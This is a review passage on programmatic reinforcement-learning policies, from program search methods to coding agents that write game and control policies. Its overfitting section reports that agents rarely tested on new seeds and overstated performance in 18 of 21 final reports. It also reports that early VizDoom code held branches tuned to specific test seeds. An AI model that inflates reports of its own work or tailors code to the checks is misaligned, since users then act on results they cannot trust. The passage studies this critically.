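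Verma and colleagues prove that the average program over *T* rounds costs more than the best possible program by at most an amount on the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in projection, and β the bias in the gradient. The errors of imperfect imitation therefore don't pile up from round to round. However, the proof assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, meaning that a blend of two policies never costs more than the average of the two. Driving violates this easily. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are both fine, but the average of the two is a collision.

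PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs, far less often than those from NDPS. But PROPEL started from a simple hand-written PID controller that was very slow and never crashed. When it started from a neural policy instead, it failed on several tracks. At least part of the improvement over NDPS must therefore come from the safe starting point, and the experiments don't show how much comes from taking turns.

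The projection step can use any program search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) proposes one for a more general language, which contains arithmetic, comparisons and if-expressions but no ready-made controllers. The search goes through every position in the current program, tries all small expressions of the right type there, and keeps the change that best matches the teacher. The old expression can be part of the new one, so programs can grow over many rounds. On a task where a pendulum has to swing up and balance, this took four rounds to find the following policy, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity:

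$$\text{torque} = \sin\theta \cdot \cos\left(e^{\,\text{sign}(\omega - 1 + (e^{\cos\theta})^2)}\right)$$

This formula is a two-way switch that the search happened to build from an exponential and a cosine. The sign function has essentially two possible values, so the cosine does too. The torque is −0.91 sin θ if ω + *e*^(2 cos θ) is greater than 1, and +0.93 sin θ otherwise. By round 56, the program had grown to 121 tokens but performed only slightly better. Anyone who wants a readable result is better off saving the program from every round than taking the last one.

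### Learning loops from a teacher without loops

Unlike these programs, state-machine policies can repeat a maneuver until some condition is met, because they store the current mode. However, a neural teacher's actions don't show where one mode ends and the next begins.

In 2020, Inala and colleagues addressed this with a loop-free teacher. For each starting position, such as one particular parking space, the teacher plans a list of simple actions and how long each one lasts, which is much easier than finding a policy that works everywhere. A loop appears in the list only as repetition, such as forward, back, forward, back. The student then fits a single set of modes and switching conditions to many of these lists. As in PROPEL, the teacher adapts to the student's limits. It revises its plans to be closer to what the student can reproduce while still reaching the goal, and the cycle repeats.

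Large state machines are hard to learn in this way because their complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes, as Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. A machine with 3 modes has 6 possible switches from one mode to another, and one with 10 has 90.

### LEAPS: turning programs into points in space

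Trivedi and colleagues wanted to find programs with loops from reward alone, using programs that control Karel, a robot in a grid world. Changing one word of a Karel program can change everything the robot does, so it is hard to search by making small edits. Their method, LEAPS, first builds a continuous space in which nearby points stand for programs with similar behavior.

To do this, they generated 50,000 random programs with an average length of about 18 tokens. They then trained an encoder network that turns a program into a list of numbers and a decoder network that turns the numbers back into a program. Programs with different text can behave identically, as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" do, so the training rewards the decoder for matching the original program's behavior as well as its text. A third network is trained to predict the robot's actions from the numbers and the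 current state of the grid.

None of this involves a particular task. For a new task, LEAPS searches the space with the cross-entropy method:

1. Pick a batch of random points.
2. Decode each point into a program and run it.
3. Shift the center of the search toward the points whose programs earned the most reward.
4. Pick a new batch around that center, and repeat.

LEAPS did at least as well as every other method Trivedi and colleagues tested on five of six Karel tasks. The exception was Harvester, where the robot has to pick up a marker from every cell. The program the researchers wrote by hand for this task is longer and more complex than most of the 50,000 random programs, so the learned space probably contains few programs like it.

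They also asked non-experts to improve LEAPS's weaker programs on three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97.1% on average, and five edits raised it by 125%. This is direct evidence that people can work with such programs, although the acknowledgments thank only three participants.

### Plain local search does better

The learned space adds complexity but turned out not to help. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) compared it with hill climbing on the programs themselves. Hill climbing starts with a random program and creates 250 variants, each with a random part replaced by new code generated from the grammar. If a variant earns more reward, the search moves to it and repeats. If none does, the search restarts from a new random program.

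Each run could evaluate up to a million programs. On the six original tasks, hill climbing got a perfect score every time. These are the average scores on four harder tasks, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL (a successor of LEAPS) | Beam search in the learned space | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
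| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

In DoorKey, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching the goal there. Every search in the learned space stopped at 0.5, even though the space contains programs that score higher.

To find the reason, Carvalho and colleagues compared how much behavior changes after a small step in the learned space and after a small edit to a program. The changes were about equal, even though only the learned space had been trained to make behavior change smoothly. But when they started hill climbing from 10,000 random points in each space, the search in the learned space was more likely to get stuck on a mediocre program with no better neighbor. Smooth changes in behavior evidently don't ensure smooth changes in reward, since a robot that walks almost the right path to the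 key can still earn nothing.

Plain search still relies on luck. Only a small share of starting programs led to a score above 0.5 on DoorKey or Snake, so the results depend on many restarts. Each program also has to run from 16 starting positions, so a full budget of a million programs requires 16 million episodes. That is practical in a fast grid simulator but not on a physical robot.

### Starting from a language model's guess

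Most random programs are useless, so a search can need fewer episodes if it starts with better ones. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) generate the first programs with a language model and then improve them by hill climbing. They call the method LLM-GS.

Language models are trained on a lot of Python but little of any small research language, so they make mistakes when they write Karel programs directly. LLM-GS describes Karel's perceptions and actions as Python functions, forbids variables and other features that Karel lacks, and asks for a Python program, which a converter translates into Karel. The model also writes its own translation in case the converter fails. This approach produced more valid programs, with higher average returns, than asking for Karel or Python alone.

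The hill climbing starts with few variants per step and increases the number as the search goes on. This makes sense if the first programs are nearly right, because improvements are then easy to find early on and rare later.

Liu and colleagues report that LLM-GS needs significantly fewer program runs than LEAPS, HPRL or plain hill climbing, which take tens of millions. In a separate test, they changed only the starting programs, and the search was significantly more efficient when it started from the language model's programs than from random ones.

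But LLM-GS also receives information that the other methods have to discover. The prompt for DoorKey explains that picking up the marker opens the door, which hill climbing discovers only if some program happens to pick up the marker and walk through. Karel is a decades-old teaching language, so the model's training data may also include solutions to similar exercises. Liu and colleagues partly address this by testing two newly invented tasks. They changed only the task description, and the gain in efficiency persisted.

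### DiPRL: making a soft program choose

Gradient methods learn from every step of an episode instead of only its total reward, but they train a soft blend of programs, and rounding that blend to a single program can ruin the policy. DiPRL, published by Hu and colleagues in May 2026, makes the blend converge to one program during training.

Its language is very small. A program is either an action or "if condition, then action, else program," so every program is a chain of conditions checked in order. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero. The only structural question is where the chain ends, and the blend assigns a probability *p*~d~ to each possible length *d*. DiPRL measures how undecided the blend is by its entropy:

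$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

If the probabilities of three lengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. If they are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, it is 0.15. At zero, the blend has become a single program. The share of probability that rounding deletes, *m*, can never exceed the entropy:

$$m \le 1 - e^{-H} \le H$$

The loss from rounding is proportional to *m*, so reducing the entropy limits the loss even if the deleted branches were good ones. DiPRL therefore trains by policy gradient and subtracts a penalty, α(*H* − *H̄*), where *H̄* is a small target. A strong penalty from the start fixes the program's structure before training has explored the alternatives, while a weak one leaves too much to round off at the end. Hu and colleagues found that no fixed α worked on all tasks, so DiPRL adjusts it during training.

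They compared DiPRL with π-PRL, an earlier method that rounds first and then fine-tunes. These are average returns over three training runs:

| Task | Neural policy (PPO) | Tree from VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.57 | −67.83 | −89.37 | −79.93 |
| Mountain Car | −98.57 | −97.13 | −171.83 | −110.79 |
| Door and key (not the Karel task) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
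| Lunar Lander | 283.11 | 164.33 | 257.21 | 260.21 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780.43 | −1107.49 | −443.80 | 723.88 |
| Pusher | −87.07 | −87.85 | −80.36 | −78.62 |
| Ant in a maze | −657.03 | −996.54 | −223.58 | 220.25 |

DiPRL improves most clearly on π-PRL in the tasks where rounding hurt π-PRL most. On the hurdles task, π-PRL's blend scored 250.36 before rounding and −848.84 right after. On Lunar Lander, where rounding lowered π-PRL's score only slightly, the two methods are tied. VIPER's trees still beat DiPRL on Acrobot and Mountain Car.

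The tasks in the last three rows are known to be hard for plain PPO, so these results don't show that programs beat neural policies in general. The ant maze shows that requiring a discrete program can still lower the score. Before rounding, π-PRL's blend scored 363.44 there, well above DiPRL's final program.

The Lunar Lander result is encouraging, given how poorly axis-aligned trees did on that task, but the program is hard to read. Lunar Lander has eight inputs, so each condition contains nine constants, and a chain of five conditions contains 45. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can understand such programs.

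### ProRL: choosing among scheduling rules

Gradients are less of an advantage when the reward comes only at the end. In job-shop scheduling, a factory processes many jobs, each needing several machines in a fixed order, and aims to finish the last job as early as possible. The only reward is the total time, so there are no step-by-step rewards that gradient methods could use and program search would ignore.

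ProRL, the method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, doesn't schedule operations directly. At each step, its program picks one of five rules that factories already use, such as "take the job with the shortest next operation." The conditions use five summary numbers, including the share of machines that are free. One program it found looks like this:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
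    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines available, and AO is the share of operations available. LD measures how unequal the machines' loads are, JD how unequal the jobs' remaining times are, and ST how unequal the operations' lengths are. If AO is 0.2, ST is 0.9 and the other three are 0.5, the first sum is −0.86 and the second is 0.19, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations remaining.

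The search has two levels. The outer level changes the program's structure by deleting a part and regrowing it. The inner level keeps each new structure fixed and tunes its constants by Bayesian optimization. This resembles NDPS, except that ProRL tunes the constants for the best schedule and doesn't need a teacher. Tuning every new structure is feasible partly because the programs are tiny, with a maximum depth of four.

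The table shows how much longer the schedules take than the best known ones, on average, for four sets of standard problems:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO choosing among the rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Constraint solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 19.18% | 14.87% | 2.80% |
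| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 11.86% | 7.08% | 2.80% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

ProRL trained for 100 episodes beat PPO trained for 10,000. With the full budget, ProRL took an average of 22 minutes per problem and PPO took 70.

However, ProRL trained a new program for each problem, so these scores don't show that a program works on problems it hasn't seen. Someone with 22 minutes to produce one schedule could run the constraint solver instead. The solver's schedules were much better on all but the largest problems in the table, though it had an hour. The case for ProRL is stronger if a factory wants to know why a job came first, or if one program turns out to work for many days of orders.

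### How much of the solution is in the language?

A skeptic can argue that the designer of the language has already solved most of the problem, and that the search may do little more than tune the solution. The racing language contains PID controllers, which engineers have used for decades in this kind of control, and ProRL's language contains the scheduling rules.

For the racing programs, this is largely true. When Verma and colleagues searched their general language without restricting it to PID controllers, they didn't find a program that could complete a lap. Removing only the if-statements raised the average lap time on the easier track from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds. The acceleration program for that track switches controllers only within 0.0001 of the center line, so the condition can hardly ever matter. On Aalborg, the harder track, the if-statement saved about six seconds out of 165.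 Trivedi and colleagues object to this kind of design because somebody has to write new templates for every task.

Even a language that looks general can contain hints about useful behavior. Carvalho and colleagues' hill climbing samples its random programs using probabilities from LEAPS. Half of the randomly chosen actions are "move," and about half of the conditions test whether the way ahead is clear. A random loop is therefore quite likely to make the agent walk until it reaches a wall, which is useful in a grid with walls.

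But a good language isn't enough to produce a good policy. Before training, ProRL's programs had random structure and constants, and their schedules were 31.12% longer than the best known ones on the 15 × 15 problems. Picking one of the five rules at random at every step did better, at 27.91%. PPO had the same five inputs and five rules as ProRL but did worse on every set of problems in the table. In Karel, Trivedi and colleagues gave a recurrent network the same perceptions as LEAPS, and it scored 0.13 on the stair-climbing task that LEAPS solved perfectly. In these cases, the inputs and actions the language provides don't explain the result, although its loops and if-statements may.

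Building in knowledge is fine if the goal is a good policy, but it becomes a problem when a paper credits the search with what the designer contributed. Three comparisons help separate the search's contribution from the designer's: a neural policy with the same inputs and actions, random programs from the same language, and a program the designer writes by hand in an afternoon. The last comparison is the rarest, and PROPEL comes closest to it. On one track, its search cut the lap time from the hand-written controller's 313 seconds to 94. The PROPEL paper describes that controller as suboptimal, though, so a more careful engineer might have closed much of the gap without search.

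The language also limits which policies the search can find. DiPRL uses the same if-else grammar on all its tasks, which makes it less open to the skeptic's charge than the racing programs, but the grammar cannot express a loop. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL may produce a readable but inferior program when a task needs a loop. A larger language can express more policies but also adds many more useless programs to the search, which is how the general racing language failed. LLM-GS suggests a way around this trade-off by starting from programs written by a language model instead of random ones. The model already knows how to write Python, and a converter then restricts the result to what Karel can express.

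## Having a coding agent write the policy

LLM-GS gives a language model a fixed set of allowed functions and uses hill climbing to improve the programs the model writes. A coding agent doesn't need the fixed set or the hill climbing. It is given a description of the task and a way to run programs, and it decides what to try next, much as a person writing a game bot would.

### The loop

Jiayi Weng began by asking Codex for a program that plays Breakout, and the first attempt was mediocre. The low score didn't help much, because the program might have confused two actions, lost track of the ball or followed a bad strategy. Weng then asked Codex to run a continuing experiment:

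1. Try out the actions and find out what the observations mean.
2. Write detectors that turn the observations into named quantities.
3. Write a policy and run full episodes.
4. Log every score and record videos.
5. Find out why the policy failed and edit the code.
6. Simplify the code, check that the score hasn't dropped, and go back to step 3.

The language model's weights don't change, so everything the agent learns about the game is stored in files. The finished program plays without the model, so its decisions cost almost nothing. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) compared such programs with a language model that chose every move, using 16 one-player text games. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a Python policy for each game, and these programs averaged 0.870 out of 1. The much larger GPT-5.2, playing directly with a high reasoning setting, averaged 0.844, although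 it scored higher in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. The GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. Lou and colleagues used only one-player games for this test because a program that plays against an opponent often has to search through possible replies during the game.

### Evolving a pool of programs

The language model has a smaller role in evolutionary methods, where it writes new programs but doesn't plan the experiments. An outer algorithm keeps a pool of programs, picks some as parents and prompts the model for a new variation. FunSearch, which produced the breadth-first search for the sparse maze, works this way.

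*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (ICLR 2026) presents MLES, a method that uses a language model to write and revise policies as programs. MLES keeps 16 programs and stores each one's code, a short explanation of the idea behind it, its score, and images of its behavior. It sometimes prompts the model for a completely different strategy, and sometimes gives it the images and has it fix what went wrong. With 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, MLES did about as well as PPO on Lunar Lander and on Car Racing, where the program has to steer from a picture. Both methods had 10,000 episodes on Lunar Lander and 8,000 on Car Racing, so the comparison doesn't show how well PPO would do with longer training.

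Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, gave PPO a million steps on Lunar Lander and got a less favorable result for code. Their best program averaged 143.6 points and PPO averaged 214. In outline, the program works like this:

```
height above 0.6:   brake if falling faster than 1.0; otherwise level out
height 0.2 to 0.6:  brake if falling faster than 0.5; otherwise correct drift and tilt
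height below 0.2:   brake if falling faster than 0.2; otherwise move toward the pad
```

Guo and colleagues emphasize that the program succeeded in 70% of episodes and PPO in only 60%, where success means scoring at least 200 points. But the program averaged only 143.6 points overall, so its unsuccessful episodes can't have averaged more than 12 points. PPO averaged 214 with a spread of 27, so most of its unsuccessful episodes probably ended just short of 200. The network is therefore the better choice here for anyone who cares about crashes.

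Scores depended heavily on the information in the prompt. With about 45 model calls each, two methods that gave the model little feedback averaged 9.1 and 6.2 points. A third, which described how the episodes had failed and added hints about the task, averaged 66.6. Running the third method for about 200 calls produced the 143.6-point program.

### Breakout from 387 to 864

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432 and clearing the second brings it to 864, the maximum. Codex found the paddle, ball and bricks by their colors, then looked for bytes in the console's memory that changed along with them. Its first policy calculated where the ball would land and moved the paddle there, which scored 99. A change to the aim raised this to 387, and three further changes did the rest:

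| Score | What went wrong | What Codex changed |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a loop that hit no more bricks | If no points come for 1,024 steps, aim slightly off the landing point |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | For these balls, aim where the ball will be in three steps |
| 839 | The off-center aim made the paddle miss near the end of the game | Reduce the offset as the ball gets close, and allow for the paddle's one-step delay |
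| 864 | | |

The 387-point version shows why the videos were useful. A programmer looking only at the score might have kept improving the policy's accuracy, even though it almost never missed. The replay showed that it was returning the ball perfectly but making no progress.

As an example of the last change, suppose the program is aiming 12 pixels to the right of the landing point to break a loop. In the second half of the game, it multiplies this offset by one eighth of the number of steps until the ball arrives, with the multiplier limited to 1. The offset is then 6 pixels with four steps to go and 1.5 pixels with one step to go.

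The final program scored 864 in all three test episodes. Codex then replaced the memory reader with color detectors, and this image-only version reached 864 after another 14,504 steps. Weng cautions against describing this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because the strategy was already finished.

### A walking robot that plans in a simulator

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator that has to run forward using eight motorized joints. Codex started with a fixed rhythm in which each joint follows a wave and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. This gait scored an average of 2,292 over five seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of an episode). Adding steering corrections and a more detailed wave raised the score to 3,162, and further parameter tuning didn't reliably help.

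Codex then added a planner. At every step, the program does the following:

1. Calculate the joint commands that the rhythm calls for.
2. Generate dozens of random sequences of small corrections for the next few steps.
3. Try out each sequence in a private copy of the simulator.
4. Apply the first correction from the best sequence, then plan again at the next step.

Control engineers call this model predictive control. It raised the average to 6,006, which Weng places in the range of common deep reinforcement-learning results.

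The planner also makes the comparison with neural policies harder to interpret. One intermediate version tried 48 sequences of eight steps, so it simulated 384 steps for every real one. The 106,300 environment steps logged for the whole search don't include these simulated steps. A PPO network doesn't test its actions in a simulator before it acts, and a physical robot could do so only if someone had built an accurate model of it.

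Programs have done worse on this kind of task when they had no simulator to plan in. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro for Python policies, ran ten candidates per round and gave the model the best one with its results. On six MuJoCo tasks, the programs were proportional controllers, which use only the proportional term of a PID controller. They scored lower than the best neural method on four of the six, including Ant. On four robot-arm tasks, where an action moves the gripper directly instead of setting the torque in each joint, the programs matched or beat the neural policies with far fewer steps. Nearly half of the score of Codex's Ant program probably comes from the simulator rather than from anything Codex worked out about walking.

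### All 57 Atari games

Breakout and Ant could be lucky choices, so Weng also ran the same procedure on the 57 games of the standard Atari set without any human hints. Codex worked on each game three times with the picture as input and three times with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The usual measure is the human-normalized score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

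Random play scores 0, and matching the human reference player scores 1. The median score over the 57 games was 0.83 for Codex's programs, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two widely used implementations of PPO.

That 0.83 uses whichever input worked better in each game, chosen after seeing the results. With the picture as input, the programs had a median of 0.81 after 9.7 million steps, while the two PPO curves were at about 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. With memory as input, the median was 0.59. On a fixed input, the programs come close to PPO but don't match it. Their advantage is early in training. After one million steps, the picture-based programs had a median of 0.32, well ahead of PPO.

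Counting environment steps also understates the resources used, as Weng acknowledges, because it leaves out the computing that went into reading logs, watching videos and writing code. Steps cost less than calls to a large language model in a simulator that runs thousands of frames per second, but more on a physical machine.

The median hides large differences between games. Codex's programs were relatively strong in Asterix, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis, among others. PPO was far ahead in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

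The 400-point score on Montezuma's Revenge is misleading in another way. It came from a fixed sequence of 86 moves that took 1,769 steps on one seed. A memorized route could work because the Atari setup switched off sticky actions, an option that randomly repeats the previous move. A single repeated move would have put the rest of the sequence out of step with the game.

### What the model already knows

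A language model's training data includes text about Atari, MuJoCo and control engineering, whereas PPO starts with random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found a clear example of this prior knowledge in Point Maze, a task in which a ball has to reach a goal. Gemini had no internet access but reproduced the standard maze from its published documentation, so the researchers replaced it with a maze of their own.

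The researchers also created random grid worlds called NoiseWorld. Each cell has a numbered type, and the researchers didn't tell the model in advance which types were walls, which were slippery and which ended the episode. The programs matched the best neural methods on all five boards, with far fewer steps. But on two of the boards, the goal gives a reward only after the agent has visited two special cells in the right order, and neither the programs nor the neural policies learned to do this. When the researchers told the model about the special cells, it wrote a program that used them. Overall, the programs matched or beat neural policies in 15 of 19 environments, counting the two boards where both failed as ties.

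The model's prior knowledge is an advantage for someone who just needs a policy. It becomes a concern when judging whether the method will work on a machine or game that nobody has written about. NoiseWorld is encouraging evidence that it can, though the model still benefited from knowing standard algorithms for finding paths in grids.

### Equal budgets and no copy of the simulator

The fairest comparison with neural policies so far comes from fluid dynamics. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) uses 13 tasks in which a controller must reduce drag, calm waves or mix fluids using jets, heaters or moving walls. The coding agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, had the same number of simulation steps as the neural methods, and steps spent on attempts it abandoned early counted toward the total. It could not read hidden variables, train a network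 or copy the simulator to plan ahead.

The coding agent's programs outscored the best of three neural methods on eight tasks, matched it on two and scored lower on three. In a three-dimensional turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best neural policy. Model usage cost an average of $11.90 per task.

Performance depended heavily on which model wrote the policy. On a scale where 1 matches the best neural policy, the average scores on the seven smaller tasks were 1.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. A researcher who tried only Gemini 3 Pro would have concluded that neural policies are clearly better.

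One controller from this study is short enough to read in full. A thin film of liquid flows down a surface and forms waves, and five jets have to flatten them. Each jet receives a row of flow measurements from just upstream, where 1 is the normal flow. The program calculates

$$s = m - 0.58\,r + 0.92\,c - 0.23\,l$$

Here *m* is the average flow minus 1, *r* is the last measurement minus the first, *c* is the middle measurement minus the average of the two ends, and *l* is the last measurement minus 1. The number *s* therefore describes the shape of the wave, and *c* is large when there is a crest in the middle. For jet number *j*, the command is

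$$u_j = -0.35 \cdot 0.95^{\,j-1} \cdot s_{\text{11 steps ago}} + 0.026$$

The program sets any command between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero. It then blends 16% of the new command with 84% of the previous one, so the jets change gradually.

Suppose a crest passes the first jet's sensors, and the flow is 1.0 at both ends, 1.2 in the middle and 1.1 on average. Then *m* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2, *r* and *l* are 0, and *s* is about 0.28. Eleven steps later, the command is −0.35 × 0.28 + 0.026, or about −0.07, so the jet pushes against the crest as it arrives. If the film is flat, *s* is 0 and the command is 0.026, which is so small that the program switches the jet off.

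The delay makes sense because the wave needs time to travel from the sensors to the jet. The exact coefficients are harder to explain, and Garnier and colleagues advise against treating them as physics. They still call the curvature term *c* dominant and conclude that the wave's shape matters more than its height. But the average *m* has a slightly larger coefficient than *c*, and the curvature contributes more in the example only because this wave is strongly curved.

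The code was also easy to adapt. When the researchers doubled the number of jets to ten, the agent kept the formula and changed four numbers, including the delay, from 11 steps to 8, and the gain, from 0.35 to 0.28. After about 500 episodes of adjustment, the new version beat the best neural policy. A drag controller also needed revision to work on a faster flow, where it scored −0.62 before the agent changed it and 0.24 afterward.

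Two of the 13 controllers don't react to the fluid. The one for mixing runs the first wall motion for 42 steps, the second for 42 steps, and then the first again until the episode ends at step 100. It is readable and might be all that the task requires, but it would not respond to a disturbance that the simulator doesn't include.

### StarCraft II and Civilization

Flow-control programs can be a few lines long. Strategy games require a program that gathers resources, scouts, builds and fights for an entire game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of a game, its raw interface and an empty file, with no starter code and no stated time limit. When the agent stopped, they froze its program and tested it on situations it had not seen. The table shows the average share of these tests that the programs won, with dashes where there is no reported result:

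| Game and opponent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished dungeon game | 39.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% | 97.9% |
| StarCraft II, Elite | 0% | 59% | – | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating opponent | – | 0% | – | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent, normal difficulty | – | 4.7% | – | 100% |

The results depend heavily on the model's generation, and one generation could solve a task on which the previous one had failed completely. The opponents are the games' built-in players, so the table doesn't show how these programs would do against strong neural policies.

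The dungeon game is a useful check on prior knowledge because Huang and Xiao wrote it themselves and never published it. Programs written in a single attempt won at most 27% of the time with any model. Letting the agent run experiments raised the win rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. The newer models also needed less computing. A session cost $72.80 with Fable 5 and $14.85 with Astra.

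Careful debugging did not guarantee a good program. In one Civilization session, five new groups of settlers disappeared. The agent assumed that enemies had killed them and twice built escorts, which didn't help. It then found a line in the log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, changed the rule for building them, and confirmed the fix by replaying the same game. But the finished program won only 2 of its 16 tests. Another agent worked for about 190 hours and played some 300 versions of its program, but its final version won none of its tests.

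### Overfitting to seeds

A program can overfit to the seeds it was tested on as easily as a network can overfit to its training data. Sometimes the code shows this plainly. Early versions of Weng's program for the shooting game VizDoom contained separate branches for particular seeds, which had to be removed. More often the overfitting is harder to see, as when a threshold of 0.31 happens to suit the ten episodes the agent kept using.

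Choosing the best of many programs has the same effect, even if nobody tunes anything. If 200 programs each have a true success rate of 50% and each plays ten episodes, there is about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times. Someone who keeps that program will believe it works 90% of the time. This is a realistic worry for evolutionary searches. Guo and colleagues, for example, scored their candidates on ten episodes each.

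Huang and Xiao looked at how agents checked their programs before stopping. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the final round of tests included no new seeds. In the larger games, where one test can take minutes or hours, many agents barely tested the finished version. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Civilization, the median number of new full-length tests was zero. Agents also tended to overestimate in their final reports how well their programs would do, with 18 of 21 claims higher than the result on unseen seeds.

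Huang and Xiao showed in an experiment that this habit can affect the program as well as the report. They paused sessions partway through and continued each one twice with the same instructions. One copy kept the old set of test seeds and the other received new ones. With Fable 5, the copy with new seeds produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Three more pairs did not finish.

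The effect did not appear with two other models. Opus 5 had mostly reached a perfect score before the pause, which left no room for improvement, and in several sessions Sonnet 5 never used the tests it was offered. So the evidence for the benefit comes from one model on one game. But new seeds are very easy to generate in a simulator, so it makes sense to hold some back from the agent whatever the size of the effect.

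### Competing against people's programs

Built-in opponents are often weak. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, the archive of an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, which contains 12 games and 1,920 human-written programs. For each game, an agent could play up to 128 practice matches against opponents of its choice and enter its program in the full ranking up to 16 times.

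Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in 6 of the 12 games, more than any of the other six models. No model came first in the other six games. Agents did better in games with short rules. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Long rules give an agent more to misunderstand, but they don't necessarily make a game deep. Go has shorter rules than any game in the set.

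In Dorado, two players mine gold, hire heroes and attack each other's base. A coding agent using the model GLM-5.3 started at rank 41. It found that sending several heroes to the same mine yields no extra gold, and that its program still counted dead miners as present. Fixing this and tracking when mines open brought the program to rank 14. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes brought it to rank 3, and a stricter rule for counterattacks brought it to rank 2. Other changes made it much worse, such as adding a fourth hero, which dropped it to rank 46. After these failures, the agent went back to its best version before trying anything else.

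More practice had limited value. Yang and colleagues tripled the budget in four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly. Two of its programs did not improve, and the other two moved from rank 26 to 19 and from 9 to 6. In each of three games tested, practicing against only the four best opponents gave the worst result, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a crushing defeat which decision to change. In all three, the agent did better with detailed replays than with win-or-lose results.

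These rankings are probably somewhat generous. The final score is the best of the official evaluations, and every evaluation uses the same opponents. The agent can study and practice against these programs, but the people who wrote them can't revise them in response.

### Cooperating with strangers

In a cooperative game, a policy can play well with a copy of itself and fail with other partners. Two neural policies that train together may settle on a private convention, such as "a hint about red means discard your oldest card," that no other partner understands. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by coding agents avoid this problem. Each agent had two hours to write a policy that would work with unknown partners, and could test the policy only with copies of itself.

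On six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, the best neural method in the main comparison averaged between 6 and 112 points, depending on the layout, when paired with partners from separate training runs. The best coding agents' programs averaged between 137 and 218. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

The card game Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, gave a more mixed result. The last column below is for games with a bot that follows conventions used by human players:

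| Policy | With a copy of itself | With policies from separate runs | With the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, trained with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Program by Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural, guided by such programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 21.69 |

The neural policy does better than the programs when its partners are also neural policies, but it plays very badly with the bot. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the programs do worse in the first two columns because Hanabi players must draw conclusions from a long history of moves, and that reasoning is hard to write as rules.

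The last row combines the two approaches. A neural policy practices with copies of itself and also pays a penalty when it departs from the program's choice:

$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

This reverses extraction by making the program the teacher and the network the student. It gives the best results with the bot and nearly the best elsewhere, but the final policy is again a network, so nobody can read it. The program is still useful as a description of the conventions the network was meant to learn.

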